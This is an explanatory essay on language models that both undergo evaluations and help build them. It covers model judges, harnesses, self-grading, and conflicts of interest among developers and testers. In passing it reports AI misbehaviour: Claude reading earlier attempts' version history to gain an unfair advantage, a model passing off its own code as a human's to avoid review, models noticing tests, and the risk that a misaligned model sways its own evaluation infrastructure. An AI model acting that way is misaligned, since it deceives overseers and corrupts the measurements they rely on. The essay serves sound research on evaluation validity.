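# When a language model is both the object of a study and a tool for building it

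## How models came to help build their own tests

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text, including answers to questions and working software. Its developers cannot predict everything it will do, so they and outside researchers give it tasks, record what it does, score the results and draw conclusions. Researchers call such a test an evaluation, or a benchmark when many groups run the same one. Much of the work in an evaluation is writing and programming, and language models now do a good part of it. In some studies, the model being tested also helps with the evaluation.

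Two developers described doing this on the same day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's catalogue of models. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and risks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Staff worked with it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can take actions on a computer such as editing files and running programs.

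Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. The company does not think this risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it believes that models trained under its current standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model discusses both points at greater length. The system card also includes a concern unrelated to the model's goals, that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

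Also on 5 February, OpenAI announced GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a model specialised in programming. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model to have been "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions of the model to debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results and evaluations, whereas Anthropic refers simply to the model. OpenAI presents the practice as a gain in speed and raises no concern about how it might affect the test results.

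Models could take on this work because they had become good programmers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, models went from solving 40% of them to more than 80% in a year. The code that runs and scores an evaluation is ordinary software, so a model that can fix other software can often fix it too. Models have since taken on other programming as well. Benzinga (2026) reported in August, citing an Anthropic risk report, that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems.

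### The stages of a small study

Most studies of language models follow similar steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, groups these steps into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division makes it easier to see where a model can help and where mistakes can be introduced.

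Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model corrects people who are mistaken. The researcher first has to choose something countable, such as how often the model points out the falsehood when a question contains a false assumption. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government institutes from nine countries and the European Union tell evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring. A model can search the literature, propose definitions and draft the plan. The likely mistake is to pick a measure because a machine can score it easily, a pressure the network warns about. If the researcher asks the model "Is this statement true, yes or no?", the answers are easy to score, but the study now measures what the model knows. Careful analysis of those answers can't show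 whether the model would speak up when a user takes the falsehood for granted.

Next, the researcher needs **test items**, 100 questions with a false assumption ("In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Medicine?", when her prizes were in physics and chemistry) and 100 with a true one, so that a model that objects to everything doesn't get full marks. A current model can write all 200 in minutes. Anthropic encourages even product managers and salespeople to add test tasks with Claude Code. But if ten of the 100 supposedly false assumptions are true, a model that answers those ten and corrects 80 of the other 90 has corrected 89% of the false assumptions, and the study will report 80%.

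Errors of this kind turn up in professional work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks that told the model to reach a stated score while the grading required it to exceed that score. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Questions and answers that are online may also end up in the training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Anthropic says in the system card that contamination may have inflated the figure.

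The researcher puts the questions to the model through a **harness**, the code that presents tasks, runs the model and records what it does. Engineers use the word in two senses. An evaluation harness runs the whole test. An agent harness, or scaffold, such as Claude Code, lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools and returning their results. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and an agent harness together, and the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model passed 57.5% of them in a harness called Terminus-2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Terminus-2, so it led by 7.9 points or 0.7 points, depending on which OpenAI score is used. Anthropic reported the 64.7% in its summary table.

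Models can now write a harness from scratch and debug an existing one. In the study of false assumptions, a line of code that cut every answer off after 50 words would spoil the result, because a model that answers first and corrects the assumption afterwards would appear never to correct it. A defect can also favor one model over another. Arize, which sells evaluation software, recounts in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* how a newer model seemed to beat an older one on a database task. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, repaired the fault. The story is second-hand and comes without numbers, but Anthropic describes a similar case from its internal tests, in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks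 by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

Now the researcher starts the **runs**. Models give different answers to the same question on different occasions, even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. The researcher therefore asks each question five times and collects 1,000 answers. A model can launch the runs, watch for crashes, restart what failed and suggest better wording for the prompts. The settings cause most of the problems at this stage. Developers let users choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and on Terminal-Bench Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at the maximum. More effort does not always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the same model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at the maximum. If a study compares one model at low effort with another at high effort, the difference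 in their scores is partly due to effort.

If the researcher, or the assistant, tries twenty prompts on the 200 questions and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck with those particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in trying to draw out a model's best performance. It recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results from another set that nobody has looked at during the adjustment.

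The next step is **grading**. When an item has one right answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with it. Code is quick and consistent, though it can be too rigid. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research results, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after an Anthropic researcher found this and other faults, though some of the gain came from a less restrictive scaffold.

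Someone has to read a paragraph of prose to decide whether it has corrected a false assumption, because no simple comparison can settle the question. With 1,000 paragraphs, the reader is now usually a model judge, a language model that grades outputs according to written criteria. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of autonomous agents that itself used models to read text, lists the known faults of such judges: they favour answers in certain positions, favour their own output, and give different verdicts when the prompt's formatting changes or the provider updates the model. The study checked both of its model-based steps against coding by hand, and only one passed.

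Even a judge that is equally accurate for every model distorts the results. Suppose it misses 10% of real corrections and credits a correction in 10% of the cases where there was none. A model that corrects 80% of false assumptions will appear to correct 74%, because out of every 100 cases the judge counts 72 of the 80 real corrections and 2 of the 20 failures. A model that corrects 60% will appear to correct 58%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 16. This is why, under the international guidance, evaluators should compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

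When the researcher analyzes the table of marks, the same marks can support very different numbers. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, then over three independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time. Either figure may be the right one to report, depending on whether a user can try again, but it is a mistake to choose after seeing both. A model that writes the analysis code makes many such choices without being asked to.

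During OpenAI's early testing of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done per turn. The model wrote several simple text-matching rules to estimate, among other things, how often users responded positively or negatively and how often it had to ask for clarification. It ran the rules over all the session logs and reported that people were happier and that it made more progress per turn. That may well be true, but OpenAI mentions no check of the rules against human reading, and a rule that counts "thanks" as a sign of satisfaction will also count "thanks, but that's wrong". There are sometimes too many records for people to check them all. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search through records of its models' runs in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged.

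The **write-up** comes last. A model can draft the text, fill in the tables and summarise the findings for readers who never see the data. An error here leaves the data intact but changes what readers believe. For example, "Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME" is accurate, but readers who don't also see the remark about contamination will give the score more weight than Anthropic does. Readers depend more on the summary when a report is long, and system cards have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from cybersecurity to the model's welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. One section is titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

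### The same model on both sides

A researcher with one subscription could use the same model at every stage above, and that model could easily be the one under study or a close relative. Developers release models in families whose members share training data, methods or ancestry, as successive Claude models do, and a judge from the same family may share some tendencies with the model it grades.

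Academic papers have begun to report the problem in their own designs. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, across several of Google's Gemini models. Its main judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also supplied 1,050 of the 8,830 responses and was the least sycophantic model in the study. A check for favouritism found instead that responses from the judge's own generation of models received somewhat higher sycophancy scores. The paper still calls the conflict "structural" and admits that the study did not log which judge scored each response. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which studies how language models treat the world's writing systems, says the greatest weakness of its original version was using a single model as both research instrument and object of analysis. The study was rerun with models from four developers.

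Every stage of the small study depends on someone being able to tell the model's mistakes from the test's. The Curie question is useful because the researcher knows which prizes Curie won. If the model under test wrote the question, built the harness and graded the answer, the same false belief about Curie could appear in both the answer key and the answer, and the study would record the answer as correct.

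## Object of study, measuring instrument and development tool

A model can have three roles in a study. It is the **object of study** if the study's conclusions are about it. It is a **measuring instrument** if its outputs become data, as the verdicts of a model judge do. It is a **development tool** if it helps build the study, by writing code, test items, analysis or text, but its outputs are not the data. A model has a **double role** when it, or a close relative, is both the object of study and an instrument or development tool in the same study.

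Papers do not always make a model's role clear, but readers can usually identify it by asking what would change if another competent model replaced it and the rest of the plan stayed the same. If the study would be about something else, the model is the object of study. If the study would be about the same thing but its measurements would come from a new source and might differ, the model is a measuring instrument. If nothing should change as long as both models did the work correctly, the model is a development tool.

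Suppose the study of false assumptions tests Claude and there are 1,000 answers to grade. If the researcher puts the questions to Gemini instead, the study is about Gemini. If the researcher keeps Claude's answers but replaces a Claude judge with a GPT judge, the study is still about Claude, but some of the 1,000 verdicts will differ. If GPT instead of Claude writes the program that adds up the verdicts, the total should be exactly the same.

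A language model used in grading can be either a measuring instrument or a development tool. A model that reads each answer and decides whether it contains a correction is an instrument. A model that writes a text-matching rule for finding corrections is a development tool, and the rule is the instrument. The researcher can read the rule, test it on answers with known grades and then leave it unchanged for the whole study. When a model grades the answers directly, it makes a new decision on each one, so the researcher can check only a sample of its decisions.

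Replacing one development tool with another should not change a study's results beyond chance variation. Some variation is expected when the tool writes test items. If two models each write 100 questions with false assumptions, the questions will differ, and so will the scores, even if every question is faultless. Two well-run opinion polls differ for the same reason. If the model under test corrects 80% of false assumptions, its scores on the two sets will typically be four or five points apart.

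### The condition that the work is correct

Calling a model a development tool assumes that its work is correct, but nobody knows whether it is when the model delivers it. Mistakes by the model under study don't threaten the results, because the study exists to count them. Researchers also expect mistakes from a model used as a judge, and can estimate how many it makes by having people grade a sample. A typical study plan doesn't account for mistakes by a development tool. If the tool writes a program to add up the judge's verdicts and the program leaves out the last 200, the incorrect total still goes into the results table as the score of the model under study.

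Errors are only part of the problem, because instructions often allow several correct versions of the same work. Two careful programmers may both follow the instructions but disagree about whether a checker should accept a rounded number, an issue that caused problems for the CORE-Bench grader. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models plan machine-learning experiments. The model that writes their code can implement one description in "correct but subtly different ways". They repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much results vary from run to run, but did not estimate how much the choice of implementation adds to that variation.

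The condition is harder to check when one model has both roles. People notice many bugs because something looks odd, such as a correct answer getting no marks or two numbers differing when they should agree. When the answer key and the answers share a false belief, as in the Curie example, nothing looks odd. Actually replacing the tool would expose mistakes peculiar to one model, but not mistakes that different models share.

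The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger drew a related distinction in *Toward a History of Epistemic Things* (1997), a study of how a Boston laboratory came to understand the way cells make proteins. Rheinberger calls whatever researchers are trying to find out about an epistemic thing, which is vague because they do not yet know what it is. Technical objects are the instruments, materials and procedures that stay fixed while they work on it. The category depends on a thing's role in an experiment, so the same thing can change from one to the other. The laboratory's test-tube system for making proteins was at first something the researchers were trying to understand. Once such systems behaved reliably, biologists could use them to investigate something else, and in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used one to decipher the first word of the genetic code.

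Rheinberger's distinction, like the replacement test, bases a model's role on its place in a study. But Rheinberger has only two categories, so judges, harness code and test items would all be technical objects. The replacement test separates them, because researchers expect to measure a judge's errors but expect code to be right. Rheinberger's distinction also depends on how much people know. A thing becomes a technical object when researchers understand it well enough to stop asking about it, which took years in the protein laboratory. In a double role, the model is both an epistemic thing and a technical object in the same experiment. The researcher runs the study because nobody knows how often Claude holds a false belief, yet relies on Claude not to hold one when it writes the answer key.

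### Roles in the software-engineering guidelines

Software engineering researchers have published a scheme that sorts studies by what the language model does in them. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón et al., 2024) listed six types after a discussion among specialists in empirical methods. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025, last revised June 2026), by a group of 22 researchers, extended the list to seven. In four of these types, models help researchers as annotators that label text, as judges that rate software and documents, as a means of synthesis that combines sources or generates artificial data, and as subjects that stand in for human participants. The other three types concern models that help software engineers, and cover studies of how engineers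 use models, studies of new tools built on models, and benchmarks.

The types overlap with the three roles but do not match them one to one. A model being benchmarked is the object of study, and a model that annotates or judges is an instrument. When a study examines engineers using a model, or a new program that contains one, the object of study includes more than the model, because the conclusions concern the people or the whole program. In synthesis, a model is an instrument if it extracts themes from interviews and the paper reports those themes as data, but a development tool if it writes artificial bug reports for testing other models. No type covers a model that writes the harness or the analysis code.

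Several of the eight guidelines are still relevant to a model's roles. The first requires researchers to disclose which models supported the study, how they used them and at what stage, and gives "code generator" as one example. If a model has several roles, researchers should declare each one separately. Another guideline requires a description of any harness that does more than call the model, and recommends reporting cases where a model suggested changes to the prompts. Baltes and colleagues also recommend comparing a commercial judge with one whose weights, the numbers that training sets, are public. This applies the replacement test to an instrument. They warn that several models may agree because they share a bias, so they advise checking a sample against human experts. They separate requirements from recommendations, and most of the requirements concern disclosure.

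None of the guidelines covers one model holding two roles. Baltes and colleagues come closest when they note that models can behave differently when reviewing their own outputs. Their example of good disclosure is DevBench, a code completion benchmark by Golnari and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote the test items, nine models including GPT-4.1 completed them, and o3-mini judged the completions. OpenAI made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Baltes and colleagues praise the separate declarations but do not comment on the shared developer.

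They tell reviewers that a study of something opaque can be a valid contribution, but that researchers must fully disclose their scientific instruments even when they cannot disclose the object of study. Full disclosure is impossible when a closed model is both the object and an instrument. If a commercial model is also the judge, for example, researchers can publish the judge's prompt and settings but not the model itself.

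### Cases that are hard to classify

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, separates two uses of models. The study concerns the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents. People add instructions to these files and rarely remove any, and Chakrabarti tests whether short notes about why each instruction exists help a model prune the files. In a statement on AI use, Chakrabarti describes models as a delegated "compiler" that wrote the code for the experiments and analysis, based on Chakrabarti's theory, hypotheses and standards. The statement separately lists the models used in the method itself as "declared in-method tools". One summarises the instructions of each test task as a general objective, and another judges answers in two of the test suites.

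The compiler is a development tool and the judge is an instrument, so the separation mostly fits the definitions. The summariser is also a development tool because it writes part of the test items. Chakrabarti reports reviewing all the code and names the models behind every reported number. But the statement does not name the models that wrote the code, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude also helped build these experiments on Claude models.

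One of the declared tools, Claude Haiku 4.5, both answers the tasks in the two judged suites and grades the answers. The design limits the harm because the judge grades every method of maintaining the instructions without being told which one produced an answer. A general leniency towards its own answers would therefore raise all the scores together. In a further experiment on real software projects, Chakrabarti used judges from OpenAI and Google. The two often disagreed about whether an instruction applied to a task, so replacing one with the other would have changed the results. Chakrabarti labelled 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with OpenAI's model on 22 and Google's on two.

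The "compiler" also went beyond the definition of a development tool. An automated research pipeline selected the format of the notes by analysing data, interpreting results and proposing hypotheses. Another competent pipeline might have chosen a different format without making a mistake, and the format had a large effect on length. On the same 64 test tasks, instruction lists without notes ended 84.1% longer than the reference, those with free-form notes 83.6% longer, and those with notes in the selected format 6.0% shorter. The pipeline therefore helped to design the remedy that the paper recommends, which makes it closer to a co-inventor.

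The same experiments are a simple case of **a model tuning its own harness**, because one copy of the model maintains the instructions that another copy must follow. The model's role depends on the claim being made. A researcher who wants to know what Claude can do when it arranges its own prompts and tools is studying Claude together with the harness it built, so the tuning is part of the behaviour under study. If the researcher then uses that harness to compare Claude with Gemini, Claude has served as a development tool, and Gemini may do worse because the harness suits Claude. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the prompt formats that suit one model correlate only weakly with those that suit another.

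Chakrabarti shows how much the choice of tuner, the model that maintains the instructions, can matter. Haiku 4.5 answered the tasks in every case. Without notes, the instruction lists ended at 1.68 times the reference length when Haiku 4.5 was also the tuner and at 6.72 times when the stronger Opus 5 was. The answers met 40.9% of the hidden requirements with Haiku 4.5 as tuner and 45.3% with Opus 5, each with a margin of error of about eight points.

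**TasteVal** is harder to classify. The model under test, called the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results but writes no experiment code. A second model, the Coder, implements each experiment, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work through the same Coder, without telling the Coder whether a person or a model was directing it. They tested 20 models, seven of them Claude models, including Opus 4.8. Their main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

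Although the Coder's work is programming, it is a measuring instrument, because it produces the trained models whose scores are the data. It does this work afresh in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn also write that a different Coder could change individual scores and the trend over time, and that a newer one might raise performance. Claude models did every other supporting job for which Jaffe and Sherburn name a model.

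| Job in TasteVal | Model | Also tested as a Researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments (the Coder) | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Screening experiment descriptions and reports | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Answering questions about the Coder's progress | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Looking for cheating in finished runs | Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Looking for signs that a model knew it was in a test | Fable 5.1 | Yes |
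| Classifying the rejected proposals of human experts | Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Rating the novelty of submissions | Fable 5.0 | No |
| Filtering data for a side experiment on prediction | Sonnet 5.0 | No |

Using the same Coder throughout means that no Researcher gets a better programmer than another, but a Claude Coder might find instructions from a Claude model easier to follow. The published rejection rates allow a partial check, because Opus 4.8 also screens the proposals and rejects those that are too vague or that dictate details of the code. It rejected about 12% of the proposals from the best human expert on each task, about 2% of those from Opus 5.5 and from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 4% from the older Opus 4.7 and about 1% from GPT-5.4. The human experts had more proposals rejected than the models did, but there is no sign that the screening favoured Claude over OpenAI's models. Rejections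 used no computing time, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten hours of computing than in their first ten.

These figures do not show how well the Coder understood the proposals it accepted. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 4.8 scored almost the same working through the Coder (0.84) as doing everything itself (0.80), which suggests that the division of labour does not lower this model's score. They did not run a comparison with a Coder from another developer, which would show whether the choice of Coder favours some models over others.

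Opus 5.5 is both the best-scoring Researcher and the auditor that looks for cheating. It found none in the official submissions of the four leading models, including its own. People check every submission the auditor flags, which lets them correct false accusations but would not catch cheating the auditor missed. Fable 5.1 did most of the work of searching transcripts for signs that a model knew it was being tested, and the result was less favorable to Fable 5.1 than to GPT-6 Astra. About half of Fable 5.1's own 16 runs mentioned a grader or verifier, while the search found no sign of such awareness in 16 runs of GPT-6 Astra.

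**A model that stands in for human participants** is a measuring instrument, although the guidelines misleadingly call it a "subject". Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer a survey as if it were 200 junior programmers and then draws conclusions about junior programmers. A different model would give different answers, but the study would still be about programmers. The model is probably a poor instrument, since Baltes and colleagues find no compelling evidence that models can simulate human participants accurately. They recommend comparing the simulated answers with those of real people.

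One of their examples belongs under "object of study" instead. Bano and colleagues had a model generate profiles of job candidates and found that it favoured men, lighter skin and slim bodies, especially for senior posts. These findings are about the model itself. A model that stands in for a person can also be both object and instrument. If a researcher tests how readily a chatbot gives in to pressure, and another copy of the chatbot plays the insistent user, the result depends on how hard that copy pushes.

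### When two models count as the same

The definition of a double role covers close relatives of the model as well as the model itself, because a related model used as a tool can pass its faults to the model under study. How this happens depends on the fault. A false belief comes from training data, while a preference for a certain style of answer may come from training data or from later training on people's ratings. Knowledge of the test questions comes only from exposure to them.

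Two copies of a model with the same weights share their beliefs and habits, though their settings may differ. In TasteVal, for example, Opus 4.8 worked at high effort as the Coder and at maximum effort as a Researcher. Copies do not share memories, so a copy that writes test questions in one session has no access to them in the next unless they reach it through a file, a prompt or further training. Baltes and colleagues warn that companies change commercial models without changing the version name, so a model that wrote the harness in March may have different weights from the model of the same name that took the test in June.

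An **earlier snapshot** is a version that the developer saved before training finished or before an update. OpenAI used such versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to diagnose the model's test results. A snapshot probably shares most of the final model's mistakes, although later training may have corrected some of them. Baltes and colleagues list as a threat to studies that test data can end up in the training of future models. If a developer trains a successor on the sessions in which an old model wrote a test, the successor may have seen the questions. It would then be a worse object of study than the old model, even though the old model wrote the test.

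Models in the **same family** can be closely or fairly distantly related. The Claude models that maintained instructions for Chakrabarti produced lists of very different lengths. Baltes and colleagues caution that findings about one release may not hold for the next in its family. Outsiders can rarely find out what two models in a family share, because most developers do not publish their training data or methods. Counting all of a developer's models as one is cautious, but will sometimes be too strict.

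Models from different companies can also be related when developers train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. The new model may acquire the other's mistakes along with its skills, so a judge from a different company may be less independent than its name implies. Using a model with public weights does not by itself solve this problem. Baltes and colleagues distinguish such models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also describe the training data in enough detail for others to build a similar model. A researcher can search the training data for the other model's text only if the model is fully open. Even two models with no such link have probably learned from many of the same web pages, so both could have picked up a mistake about Marie Curie's prizes that enough websites have copied.

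## Whether the double role is a conflict of interest

People who worry about a model helping to test itself often call the arrangement a conflict of interest, a phrase with a fairly exact meaning in research ethics. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, and many others have repeated this definition.

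The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, keeps the two interests but defines the conflict as a risk, which exists whether or not anyone gives in to the influence. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and runs a trial of its drug has a conflict from the first day, even if she analyses the data perfectly. The committee ignores her motives because outsiders can rarely discover them and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Judging her by the trial is not enough either, because many of the people who rely on it cannot assess its quality, and those who can may discover a problem too late.

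Other secondary interests include promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. The committee says that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more. Conflicts are more severe when the interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, the person has a lot of discretion, the consequences affect many people, or nobody reviews the decisions.

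### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

The OECD's 2003 *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. Officials have an actual conflict if their private interests could improperly influence their work, a potential conflict if this would become true once they took on a new duty, and an apparent conflict if their interests only seem able to influence their work. Someone who owns shares in Google and grades Gemini's answers has an actual conflict. A colleague who owns the same shares but runs the project's website has a potential conflict, which would become actual if they started grading too. If readers distrust a grader who has the same surname as a Google executive but is unrelated to them, the conflict is only apparent.

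An actual conflict in this sense does not require actual bias. When a private interest has distorted an official's work, the OECD calls it misconduct or abuse of office. *Potential COI* (2017), a note on the website of the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises McCoy and Emanuel's objection that people use the word "potential" to suggest there is no conflict until bias or harm occurs. The Institute of Medicine committee dislikes the term "perceived conflict" for the same reason, and adds that it allows uninformed critics to accuse people who have behaved properly. Neither objection applies to the OECD's potential conflict, because the official in that case has not yet taken on the duty that would create the risk.

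All these definitions assume a person with a duty and an interest that could interfere with it. When a model has a double role, it is less clear who that person is. The interest could belong to the developer, the researcher or the model, or nobody may have one.

### The developer's interest in good scores

Good scores help a developer attract customers and investors, so a developer that tests its own model has an actual conflict of interest. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on holding AI developers accountable, quotes the engineering association IEEE, which called self-certification by developers "a clear conflict of interest". NTIA still valued self-assessment because developers have access that outsiders lack and, in 2024, their internal tests were more mature than independent ones. But it thought that companies might be more forgiving of themselves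 and that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 behaved better in alignment tests than other developers' models. It also reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide, and described a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Publishing bad news is a reason to trust Anthropic more, but the conflict of interest remains because the company chose most of the tests and decided how to describe the results.

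Anthropic's interest in a high score does not depend on the double role. The company would gain just as much from one if its staff wrote every test by hand. If a student with no ties to Anthropic uses Claude to test Claude, the company's interest cannot directly affect the study. The double role does change who makes the small decisions. A reviewer can ask an employee why they dropped a broken question, but when a model drops one while writing a thousand lines of code, the staff may not know that it made a choice. The Institute of Medicine committee gives hidden decisions in clinical trials as an example of the discretion that makes conflicts of interest worse.

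### Organisations that test other companies' models

An outside tester does not share the developer's interest but may have one of its own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, discusses companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Its main example is Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere. Scale AI keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But a company that ranks its customers' models has a reason to write tests that suit those customers.

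Readers can allow for a developer's interest more easily than for a private test company's, because they know whose product a system card describes. A test company's ranking looks neutral, and readers who cannot see the test questions cannot check whether those questions favour a customer. However, the company cannot please all its customers, since they compete with one another, and its rankings are of little use if nobody trusts them. The article proposes that such companies disclose their financial incentives, which would at least show readers which developers are customers.

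The funding of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, shows why disclosure matters. Epoch AI developed the test with more than 60 mathematicians, and OpenAI paid for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an agreement prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing the model on problems withheld from OpenAI.

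A tester can favour some models even when no money is involved. The ICLR article describes a simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the expert staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the new models' responses to about 800 queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. In Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that some leaderboards use, that model was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. Without a third judge, the simulation cannot show which of the two was biased, but it suggests that two honest companies could publish different rankings because each had helped to train one of the models.

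Non-profit testers also have ties to developers. The research group Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026. It refuses funding that would give a donor control over its publications, and it recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but the companies it tests give it access to their models and free tokens for using them.

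The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed common rules. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that test them from inside, and that those organisations should not have other significant business with the companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. For example, its question about whether evaluators work for the company covers only the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month, or who is discussing a job there, can answer no. The OECD notes that many people regard negotiating a future job as a conflict of interest.

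A tester can also have an interest in a bad result. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI chose the company Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has its shares, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from an unfavourable report on OpenAI.

Transluce's policy has rules about people, money and shares, but none about which models its staff use to build a test. METR uses its free tokens partly for engineering, so it could build tests of a developer's models with help from those same models, using tokens the developer donated.

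### The researcher's interest in the tool

A researcher with no ties to a developer may still have a reason to trust a tool too much. If a model wrote 200 questions and a harness in an afternoon, checking its work properly means giving up some of the time it saved. When the model is also the object of the study, the results can make this worse. Suppose Claude wrote the questions for the study of false assumptions, and the study finds that Claude holds many false beliefs about Nobel prizes. The researcher should then check every question about prizes, which is extra work that a good result for Claude would not have created.

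The researcher may not notice this influence. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that people with a financial interest may, without realising it, bias judgements about data and even readings of objective measurements. It adds that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than misconduct, because biased researchers do not know they have changed their behaviour.

It is debatable whether wanting to save time should count as a conflict of interest, since every labour-saving instrument offers the same temptation. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab 2019) defines conflicts by their threat to good judgement "in the broadest terms", which would probably include this motive. The Institute of Medicine committee would probably exclude it, at least for now, because the committee wants to limit charges of conflict to circumstances that policies specify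 based on past experience, and researchers have little experience of relying on a tool they are also testing.

Researchers can limit their own discretion by fixing rules before they see the results. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol logs in which a database query had never returned its results. Rocchia tested whether the model would be more likely to report the missing data if it had to add a structured record to its answer. The record's format came from a tool Rocchia had written, which Rocchia declared as a conflict of interest. A Claude model graded the answers, and Rocchia graded a sample without seeing which instructions had produced each one. Under a rule fixed in advance, Rocchia's grades could cancel a finding but not create one.

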